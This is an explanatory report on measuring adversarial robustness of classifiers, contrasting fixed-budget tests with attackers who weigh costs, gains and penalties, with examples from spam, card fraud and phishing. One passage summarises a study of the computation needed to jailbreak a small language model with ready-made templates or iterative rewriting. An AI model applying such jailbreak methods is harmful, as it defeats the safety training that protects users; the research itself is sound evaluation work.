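# Measuring and reporting adversarial robustness when the attacker can decline to attack

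## The standard robustness test and the attacker it assumes

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Evaluators mostly measure it on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". They alter each test input as harmfully as a fixed size limit allows and count how many the classifier still gets right. The test assumes an attacker who can alter inputs without money, effort or risk and has no reason to leave any of them alone. Spammers and fraudsters have to spend money or effort or take risks, and they can leave an input alone when the gain from an attack wouldn't justify this. A model can therefore hold up much better against them than its test score suggests.

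Researchers call an input that someone has designed to cause an error an adversarial example. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture with its two labels: "panda" before, "gibbon" after. The recipe, which its inventors named the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. The attacker works out how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

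$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the classifier's parameters. Each pixel changes only slightly, but all the changes push the loss in the same direction. A maxout network, another type of classifier, misclassified 89.4% of such examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The threat model

The attacker's change, $x' - x$, is called the perturbation and is usually written $\delta$. An evaluator has to state which perturbations count and who is making them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

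The attacker's goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the reverse. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume the attacker fully knows how the defence works, because designs leak.

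The limit on the size of a perturbation is part of the attacker's capability. Evaluators measure that size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many features (pixels, words, columns of a table) the attacker changed. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, $\ell_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) notes that $\ell_\infty$ is often preferred for images because it does not depend on the picture's resolution.

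The evaluator then fixes a budget $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on the larger ImageNet. On the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to eight steps. These budgets come from earlier work and were chosen so that no permitted change should alter a picture's true label. They are not based on an estimate of the attacker's resources. The test assumes that the attacker can make any change up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty but cannot exceed it. This report calls such an attacker a "fixed-budget attacker".

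### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly whatever the stated attacker does to them. The remainder is the robust error:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \ne y\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is the 0–1 error, which is 1 if the model $f$ gets the perturbed input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The maximum is 1 if at least one perturbation within the budget causes an error. The expectation averages these maxima over inputs, with each input weighted equally. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each input.

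Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the error it wants, and it means little without a stated denominator. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Out of 10,000 images, the model classified 9,368 correctly before the attack and 7,371 under it, so the attacker caused 1,997 new errors. The success rate is 21.3% if the denominator is the images the model originally classified correctly, and 26.3% if it is all 10,000 images and the 632 initial errors also count as successes. Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the original input must be one the model classified correctly.

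Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Evaluators instead run attack algorithms that search for a harmful perturbation. A failed search does not prove that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that withstood the previous ones. AutoAttack can still miss harmful perturbations. The second entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a better-adapted attack lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and still lists that model as the most robust on this task.

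Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy models lose in exchange for these scores. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the comparison average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.50% clean accuracy. The robust models' clean accuracy is on average about 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. Robust models therefore tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs whether or not anyone attacks, so it matters how closely the test's attacker resembles a real one.

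### The option to do nothing

The maximum in the formula runs over all perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$, including zero, so the standard attacker can already leave an input alone. Robust error can therefore never fall below clean error, because the attacker succeeds whenever the model gets an unperturbed input wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the use of unperturbed inputs the test set attack. They observe that many defences increase clean error and so leave the model more exposed to this attack.

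However, when the attacker loses nothing by attacking, the option to decline does not change any score. If some perturbation within the budget causes an error, the attacker has no reason not to use it. If no such perturbation exists, the model answers correctly whether or not the attacker tries.

An attacker may decline to attack when larger perturbations reduce what the attacker gains. A spammer who disguises more words in a message weakens the sales pitch, and at some point the disguise is no longer worth it. An attacker may also face an expense for each attacked input, however small the change, because each attempt might need a new account or a stolen card number. That expense can deter attacks even on inputs whose classification would be very easy to change.

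An attacker can also be penalized for failing or being detected. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden image. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack at 8/255, the usual budget, alters test images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) proposes that an attacker who expects to be caught can subtract the expected loss from the gain.

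Gains also differ between inputs. In an example from Kireev and colleagues, a fraudulent transfer of $2,000 that evades a detector may be worth far more to the thief than one of $200. This difference doesn't change which transfers the thief attempts when attacks are free, because even the $200 transfer is worth making. But if each attack costs $300, a thief who attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost will attempt only the $2,000 transfer.

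### From costs to size limits

Models of attackers who weigh costs against gains predate the standard robustness test. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, who incurs a cost for every change to a message and gains from every message that gets through. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would fool the filter, makes them if they cost less than the gain, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

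Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got past the filter and lost 1 for each word changed. With no attacker, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add innocent words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The spammer had no worthwhile disguise for the other 73, so it sent them unaltered and the filter caught them. A filter built to expect the spammer's strategy missed 93 messages when the spammer could add words and 164 when it could only use synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues simply chose the point values, and different values would change the counts. They also assumed that the spammer had perfect knowledge of the filter.

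*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that last assumption. Its attacker learns about the filter by sending it messages and seeing which ones pass. The attacker starts from an ideal message, and each change makes it less useful, some more than others. For example, deleting the product's name hurts a sales pitch more than deleting most other words. Lowd and Meek call this loss the adversarial cost, and define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message the filter lets through. They proved that for linear classifiers, which include many spam filters, an attacker can come close to this minimum with a manageable number of queries. When the features only record whether each word is present, and every change has the same cost, the attacker can get within a factor of two of the minimum.

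Li and colleagues trace the field's shift towards images to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that imperceptible changes could make image classifiers fail. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers then largely replaced costs with mathematical distances. Costs are harder to assign to images than to spam, because editing spam can weaken its sales pitch, while changing a pixel has no established cost. Keeping the distance small also lets an evaluator assume that a slightly altered panda is still a panda and grade the model without asking a person. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, say that the norm limit in the 2014 work was intended as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might carry over to other problems, which they judge it has not.

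By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could find the same rules in well over fifty papers, many of which cited security as the reason for the work. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. The literature's favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Making one takes skill and may not work on the car in question, whereas anybody can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Their objection was that the standard attacker picks a difficult method when an easy one is available. They also doubted that the usual norms measure how visible a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures it counts as a large perturbation in all of these norms.

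### What the fixed budget is good for

The fixed-budget attacker has outlived this criticism, and for reasons that anyone who wants to replace it should take seriously.

Worst-case testing doesn't require the evaluator to guess the attacker's motives. Kireev and colleagues, who argue for taking the attacker's costs into account, admit that a defender may not know the attacker's capabilities and has to rely on domain knowledge. A wrong guess about a fraudster's expenses can make a weak system look safe. Worst-case testing is also useful where there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for failures may find it.

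A shared budget also makes models comparable. Croce and colleagues could put more than 120 models on one leaderboard because every entry on a given list faces the same perturbation limit. If each developer supplied a private estimate of the attacker's costs instead, a model might score better only because its developer assumed higher costs.

The strongest argument is mathematical. Take any attacker who stays within $\varepsilon$ but chooses by some rule of its own, perturbing some inputs fully, some slightly and others not at all. Write $\delta(x)$ for its choice on input $x$. Since $\delta(x)$ is one of the perturbations in the maximum,

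$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta(x)) \ne y\} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \ne y\}$$

holds for every input, and therefore on average. Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is a floor under the model's accuracy against all such attackers, whatever they pay and whatever they want.

The guarantee covers only attackers with the same limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-regarded defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break within its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. They ignored the budget and altered the background pixels, leaving the digit legible. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker who weighs the effort involved may well prefer a large, easy change like this to a small, laborious one, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

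The guarantee also applies to the true robust accuracy, but an evaluator has only a measured value, which can be too high. Gilmer and colleagues cite three re-examinations that together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

Where robust accuracy is a valid lower bound, it can be far below the model's actual accuracy against an attacker who stays within the budget but chooses which inputs to attack. Clean accuracy is an upper bound, because an attacker who wants errors will leave alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong. For the average model in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy against such an attacker could be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

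## Writing down the attacker's choice

Where a model's accuracy falls between those two bounds depends on which inputs the attacker finds worth attacking. An evaluator who writes down the attacker's costs and gains can predict which inputs those are with simple arithmetic. The prediction is easiest when the attacker knows exactly what every change costs and how the classifier will respond to it.

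### When success is certain

Let $c(x, x')$ be the cost of turning an input $x$ into $x'$. The minimum cost of an input is the least the attacker must spend to flip the model's decision on it:

$$c^*(x) = \min_{x'} \{\, c(x,x') : f(x') \ne y \,\}$$

It is zero if the model already gets the input wrong, and infinite if no change within the attacker's power would work. Let $g(x)$ be the gain, which is what a successful attack on $x$ is worth to the attacker, in the same units as the cost. The net gain is $g(x) - c^*(x)$, and the attacker perturbs the input when

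$$0 < c^*(x) < g(x)$$

When the cost equals the gain, the attacker is indifferent between attacking the input and leaving it alone. That cost is the break-even cost.

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper follows this rule. They define the gain as what the spammer gets when a message passes minus what the spammer gets when the filter catches it, which assumes that the message is sent either way. A spammer who earns 20 from a delivered message and loses 3 from a blocked one will therefore pay up to 23 for a disguise. If the spammer can withhold the message, the alternative is worth 0, so the spammer will pay at most 20.

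The rule gives each input its own budget, $g(x)$. The attacker will make any change that costs less than this, whereas a fixed-budget attacker will make any change that costs up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the input. The utility-bounded attacker of Kireev and colleagues works the same way but subtracts a required profit margin from the budget.

This example applies the rule to ten invented inputs with minimum costs of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The model already misclassifies the input with a cost of 0, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker with a fixed budget of 4 can flip the five inputs that cost 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. With the original mistake, the model makes six errors, so its robust accuracy is 40%. An attacker who gains 4.5 from each success and has no budget limit attacks the same five inputs, so robust accuracy is also 40%.

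| Minimum cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain if a success is worth 4.5 | – | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Same, with a charge of 1 per attacked input | – | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −6.5 |

Two of these inputs lie within half a unit of the break-even cost, so a small error in the assumed gain changes the score. At a gain of 3.5, accuracy would be 50%, and at 5.5 it would be 30%. Real costs can bunch together much more tightly. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed minimum costs for phishing websites that a detector had caught. They assigned a cost of about one unit to changes that the operator could make within a day, such as a new security certificate, and four or more to changes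 that take weeks, such as building up traffic. About 31% of the sites could evade detection for one unit, and the median cost was two units for all four types of model they tried. An evaluator who assumed a gain of 1.5 for the phisher would expect about 31% of the caught sites to get through, while one who assumed 2.5 would expect at least half.

### A charge for every attacked input

If every attacked input also requires something like a new account, the attacker pays a price $k$ on top of the cost of the change, and the rule becomes

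$$c^*(x) + k < g(x)$$

*Randomization matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) similarly penalises the attacker according to the share of points it moves. In the ten-input example, a penalty of 1 per attacked input makes the input with a minimum cost of 4 unprofitable, because the total cost would be 5 and the gain only 4.5. The attack share (the fraction of all inputs that the attacker perturbs) drops from 50% to 40%, and accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. Once the penalty exceeds 3.5, even the input with a minimum cost of 1 isn't worth attacking, and accuracy returns to 90%, although no input has become harder to flip.

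The defender can do worse when the attacker's gain differs between inputs. Suppose there is no charge and the attacker gains 20 from the most robust input, which costs 10 to flip, but still gains 4.5 from each of the others. The attacker now flips that input as well, for a profit of 10, the largest in the set, and accuracy falls to 30%.

### When an attack may fail

An attacker often can't be sure that a perturbation will work. Let $p$ be the probability of success, $G$ the gain from a success, $L$ the penalty for a failure and $c$ the cost of the attempt, which the attacker pays whatever happens. The expected net gain is

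$$pG - (1-p)L - c$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability. The attacker should attack when

$$p > \frac{c+L}{G+L}$$

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 5 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. Without the penalty it would be only 0.1, so most of the deterrence in this example comes from the penalty for failing. Doubling the cost raises the threshold to 0.47, while doubling the penalty raises it to 0.55.

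Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, states an equivalent rule for scammers choosing whom to pursue. A target is worth pursuing only if the chance of success times the net profit exceeds the chance of failure times the loss. In the example, a success nets 9 and a failure loses 6, so the two products are equal, at 3.6, when $p = 0.4$. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues use the same threshold in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021), which models a game between an attacker and a defender. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) applies a similar calculation to people who try to fool biometric sensors, for instance with a mask. It does not measure attack costs and cautiously sets them to zero, which would lower the threshold in the example from 0.4 to a third.

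Most classifiers give the same answer every time they see the same perturbed input, so the attack either works or doesn't, and $p$ expresses the attacker's uncertainty about which. An attacker who can test the input privately, and discard it if it fails, doesn't need to gamble. The rule for certain success then applies again, with the cost of the trials included. An evaluator therefore has to settle what the attacker can test before committing to an attack, because a penalty for failure doesn't affect an attacker who never submits a failing input.

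### How strongly to attack

So far the attacker has only chosen whether to attack. Attackers can often also raise their chance of success by spending more. Suppose an attacker can perturb an input at strengths 1 to 5, each unit of strength costs 1, and failure carries no penalty. The table shows the expected net gain for four values of a success.

| Strength | Chance of success | Gain of 4 | Gain of 5 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 25 |
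|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.80 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 14.50 |
| 4 | 0.85 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 4.50 | 17.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | −1.40 | −0.50 | 4.00 | 17.50 |

At a gain of 4, every strength loses money, so the attacker does nothing. Strength 3 becomes profitable when the gain passes 3/0.7, or about 4.29. At that point the attacker goes straight from no attack to strength 3, and the chance of an error on that input jumps from 0 to 70%. Strengths 1 and 2 are not the best choice at any gain.

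The jump comes from the shape of the success curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The first unit of strength gives a 5% chance of success, and the third adds 40 percentage points. A weak attack incurs the cost of the first unit without getting the benefit of the third. An attacker therefore starts at the strength with the best ratio of success to cost, which here is strength 3. From there, another unit is worth adding if the gain times the added chance of success exceeds 1. Strength 4 adds 15 points and becomes the best choice at a gain of about 6.67. Strength 5 adds only 5 more and becomes the best choice at a gain of 20. If each unit had added less than the one before, the attacker would have started at strength 1 and moved up gradually.

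A penalty for failure can raise the attacker's success rate by giving the attacker a reason to choose a stronger attack, which fails less often. At a gain of 6, the attacker chooses strength 3 and succeeds 70% of the time. With a penalty of 2 per failure, the expected payoff is 0.6 at strength 3 and 0.8 at strength 4, so the attacker switches to strength 4 and succeeds 85% of the time. The penalty would have to exceed about 7.3 to stop the attack altogether.

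The attacker's choice of method matters as much as the choice of strength. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it takes to "jailbreak" language models, or get them to answer harmful requests they should refuse. They compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had received extra safety training. The method that needed the least computation wraps the request in ready-made templates. To succeed on half of the requests, it needed an average of 21.2 trillion operations per request against the original model and 24.5 trillion against the safer one. Another method, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, needed 31.3 trillion and 44.8 trillion. An evaluator who tested only the rewriting method would conclude that the safety training had increased the computation needed for an attack by 43%. But an attacker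 who is content with a 50% success rate will use the templates, for which the increase was only 16%.

### Whether to enter at all

An attacker may have to pay for tools, data or research before attacking a single input. This fixed cost $F$ doesn't affect which inputs are worth attacking once the attacker has paid it. It affects whether the attacker starts. Attacking pays if the profits from all the worthwhile inputs add up to more than the fixed cost:

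$$\sum_{x:\, c^*(x) > 0} \max\{0,\; g(x) - c^*(x)\} > F$$

The sum leaves out the inputs that the model already gets wrong, since the attacker benefits from those without attacking. At a gain of 4.5, the five worthwhile inputs in the example yield profits of 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 10.5. The attacker therefore attacks if the fixed cost is 10, which leaves accuracy at 40%, but does not if it is 11, which leaves accuracy at 90%. A charge of 1 per attacked input would cut the total profit to 6, so a fixed cost of 7 would be enough to prevent every attack.

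A fixed cost deters an attacker only if the attacker can still avoid it. Money already spent is gone whether or not the attack goes ahead, so the initial costs in Samsinger and colleagues' game never influence the attacker's choice. An evaluator who relies on such a cost should check that attackers haven't already bought the tools for some other purpose.

The fixed cost also has to be compared with the profit from everything the attacker could use the tools on. If the detector handles 10,000 inputs with the same mix of costs, the possible profit is 10,500. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) makes this point about software that many organisations install. A thief who finds a flaw in it can rob one organisation after another, so an organisation isn't safe just because the search would cost more than its own assets are worth. A company that buys the same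 fraud detector as its competitors is similarly exposed. The paper also shows that doubling the chance that each theft exposes the flaw halves what the flaw is worth to the thief.

There is some evidence that fixed costs hold attackers back. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite counts showing that mass attackers used about 100 of 50,000 known software vulnerabilities. They argue that attackers put off developing new attacks because doing so is expensive and the old ones are still profitable. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly exploit one vulnerability per software version and prefer those that are easy to exploit. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec support these predictions. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give a similar explanation for why most internet users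 go unharmed. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it brought in. These studies concern software flaws and stolen passwords, and attacks on classifiers may have quite different fixed costs.

Fixed costs can also fall. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing it. Programs with few users are therefore poor targets, because attacking one with 10,000 users doesn't cost a thousand times less than attacking one with 10 million. They argue that language models will make attacks on these programs cheap enough to be worthwhile. A system that owes its 90% accuracy to a fixed cost of 11 would drop to 40% if that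 cost fell to 10, with no change to the model or the inputs.

### When a fixed budget gives the same answer

The standard test exactly represents a profit-seeking attacker if all gains are equal, success is certain, there is no fixed cost, and the test measures a perturbation's size by its cost to the attacker. The budget is then the break-even cost, or strictly a value just below it, since an attacker who only breaks even has no reason to attack. The match still holds if the attacker pays the same charge for each attacked input, because this lowers the budget equally for all inputs. Under these conditions, an evaluator can keep the usual attack algorithms and needs to justify only one number, the budget.

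Even then, the two attackers match only in the errors they cause. On the input that costs 1 to attack, the profit-seeking attacker spends 1, while the standard test's algorithm, with a limit of 4, may spend all 4. The perturbed inputs from the standard test may therefore look more suspicious than the real attacker's to someone inspecting them.

Unequal gains break the equivalence, even when the accuracies match. If the input that costs 10 is worth 20 to the attacker, accuracy is 30%. A fixed budget of 5 also gives 30%, but its extra error is on the input that costs 5, so the test counts the valuable input as safe. The evaluator would have to raise the budget to 10 to make that input fail, and accuracy would then be 0%, so no single budget reproduces this attacker's choices.

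The budget also gives the wrong accuracy when attacks can fail. Suppose each success is worth 9, each attack has an even chance of working, and failure carries no penalty. The expected gain is 4.5, so the attacker attacks the same five inputs as before. On average only half of those attacks succeed, so expected accuracy is 65% rather than 40%. The budget correctly predicts which inputs the attacker perturbs but overstates the damage. With a fixed cost, the budget can be wrong about both the inputs and the damage, since the attacker may not perturb anything.

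A perturbation can itself reduce the attacker's gain, as when a disguise weakens a sales pitch. The cheapest successful change may then not be the best one. A spammer would rather pay 3 for a disguise that leaves the message worth 10 than pay 2 for one that leaves it worth 5. In such cases, an evaluator has to search for the change with the highest net gain. How much this matters depends on the application. Kireev and colleagues assume in their main experiments that the attacker can't change the gain, and report that dropping this assumption made no significant difference to their results.

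### Attackers who misjudge the odds

All of these rules assume an attacker who calculates correctly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, examine what would happen if everyone facing a classifier did so. People would change their features just enough to reach the decision boundary, or not at all. If lenders required a credit score of 620, scores would show a gap just below 620 and a pile-up at the cutoff. American credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff, show no such break. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show breaks when teachers could nudge a pupil's mark over the line, but these disappeared after grading reforms. Rules with sharp thresholds therefore seem to describe people who know the rule and fully control the outcome, as those teachers did, better than people who have to guess.

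Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. Another way to allow for mistakes is quantal response, one of three models of imperfect attackers in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021). Attackers choose partly at random, but less often choose options that pay badly. In a common version, the probability of attacking an input with net gain $u$ is

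$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda u}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. In the ten-input example with a gain of 4.5 and $\lambda = 1$, the attacker has a 38% chance of attacking the input that costs 5, at a loss, and a 38% chance of passing up the input that costs 4. If every attack that the attacker does make succeeds, expected accuracy is 41.5%, close to the 40% for a flawless attacker. The mistakes nearly cancel out. They also smooth the result, so that accuracy no longer drops by ten points when the gain passes 5.

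Other mistakes are systematic. People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, and *BASCPS* (2020) describes this with a formula that turns a true probability $p$ into a perceived one:

$$w(p) = \exp\!\big[-(-\log p)^{\alpha}\big]$$

That study applies the formula to defenders, but the formula isn't specific to them. An attacker with $\alpha = 0.5$ treats a 5% chance as if it were 18% and a 90% chance as if it were 72%. For a gain of 10 and no penalty, this attacker would pay 1 for the 5% chance, which is worth 0.5, and refuse to pay 8 for the 90% chance, which is worth 9. An evaluator who assumes the attacker weighs probabilities correctly will miss some of the low-probability attacks that this attacker tries.

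Attackers may also dislike losses more than they like equal gains. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) models such attackers as leaning towards low-risk, low-reward actions. In the earlier example, where a success nets 9 and a failure loses 6, an attacker who counts losses double needs a success probability of 0.57 instead of 0.4. The same study models the opposite error, in which attackers persist with a poor target because they have already put so much into it. There is little direct evidence on how attackers differ in this respect. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) reports that attackers with less appetite for risk relied more on techniques for keeping their access to a system, but this correlation doesn't give evaluators a number to put into the formula.

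Even a careful attacker has to estimate $p$ from experience, which Herley shows is hard when good targets are rare. If 1% of targets are vulnerable and the attacker can't tell which, attacking all of them pays only if a success nets more than 99 times what a failure costs. Attackers can do better by learning to recognise the vulnerable ones, but they first have to find enough of them to learn from. Herley calculates that making vulnerable targets ten times rarer can reduce the number of victims a thousandfold.

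However, an evaluator can't rely on attackers' mistakes to protect a system, because some mistakes lead to more attacks. An attacker who believes each success is worth 5.5 when it is worth 4.5 will flip the input that costs 5. The attacker loses 0.5, but the model's accuracy still falls to 30%. Accuracy against a perfectly rational attacker is therefore a prediction, not a lower bound.

### Attackers who want damage at any price

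Some attackers aren't looking for a profit. Schechter and Smith analyze only thieves, who avoid attacks they expect to lose money on, and say that terrorists may attack anyway. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues list curiosity, ideology and national security among the reasons for past attacks, but also leave them out of their model. These attackers still value something, but its worth to them in money may be so high that no realistic cost, charge or penalty would outweigh it.

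If the gain is practically unlimited, an attacker following the break-even rule flips every input it can. In the example, an attacker who can spend 10 on each input brings accuracy down to 0%. An input is safe from this attacker only if its minimum cost is more than the attacker can spend. The fixed-budget test is then the right one, provided that the evaluator bases the budget on what the attacker can spend.

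## Estimating costs and gains for a real attacker

The break-even rule needs a cost for every change an attacker might make and a gain for every input, whereas the fixed-budget test needs only one number. Kireev and colleagues estimated these costs and gains for detectors of automated Twitter accounts, fraudulent card payments and home-loan applicants who will default. Many of their prices are guesses, but an evaluator with better prices can follow the same steps.

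### Pricing each change

The first step is to list the changes the attacker could really make. The card-fraud data describe about 600,000 transactions, and Kireev and colleagues assume that a thief can alter three features of each: the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. They put a price on each change and add the prices up:

$$c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i')$$

Here $c_i(x_i, x_i')$ is the price of changing feature $i$ from its original value $x_i$ to a new value $x_i'$. These prices don't have to behave like distances. For example, raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. No norm measures how far an Android phone is from an iPhone, but an evaluator can list what the thief pays to switch. The change can be large or easy to notice, as long as it is possible and the attacker can afford it.

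| Detector | Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | Likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 |
| Twitter bots | Tweets or replies posted | $2 |
| Card fraud | Type of device | $0.10 |
| Card fraud | Email domain | $0.20 |
| Card fraud | Type of card | $20 |
| Home loans | Email address, or day and hour of application | $0.10 |
| Home loans | Income | $1 per extra dollar |
| Home loans | Phone number | $10 |
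| Home loans | Ownership of a car or home | $100 |
| Home loans | Level of education or family status | $1,000 |
| Home loans | Outside credit score | $10,000 per step |

Kireev and colleagues based their prices for Twitter accounts, cards and phone numbers on black markets. They chose the two largest prices, $1,000 and $10,000, for illustration.

The credit-score price depends on the starting value. In "piggybacking", a borrower pays someone with excellent credit to share it. Kireev and colleagues assume that each step closes half the gap between the borrower's score and the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs $10,000, and going from 0.75 to only 0.875 costs another $10,000:

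$$c(x,x') = 10{,}000 \times \log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Adding up the prices of individual changes assumes that no two changes share an expense. If a stolen card came with access to its owner's email account, the attacker would pay once for both changes, and the sum would be too high.

Some combinations of changes are impossible however much the attacker spends. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page whose links are all empty although 20% of them lead to other sites. Its system searches a data set for rules that genuine records almost never break, then adjusts each attack to obey them. An evaluator who skips this step may count attacks that nobody could carry out. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk detectors, similarly tests whether an attacker can evade detection while changing only realistic features and keeping the record valid.

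Ben-Tov and colleagues also avoid setting prices by hand. Their cost measure combines the number of features changed with the size of the largest change, after rescaling the features to make them comparable. An evaluator can compute this for any table of data, but it doesn't reflect what the attacker pays. A new card and a new device each count as one changed feature, although the card costs 200 times as much on Kireev and colleagues' list. The result also isn't in dollars, so an evaluator can't subtract it from a dollar gain.

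Allagan and colleagues, who measure changes to phishing sites by the time they take, have the same difficulty and leave converting that time into money as an open problem. They support using time with earlier research, which found that the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours, so a change that takes weeks is useless to most phishers whatever it costs. A stricter version of their estimates assigns an infinite cost to making a site's age or traffic look fully legitimate.

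### Prices from real markets

Some attackers' expenses are public. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message on more than 500 platforms. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, appeared in *Science*. An attacker who needs a new account for every attempt pays this price for each attacked input. Over the year to July 2025, verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and the rules require photo ID.

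An attacker's cost depends on how often a purchase works as well as on its list price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If both vendors charged $0.26 and gave no refunds, a verified account would cost about $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second.

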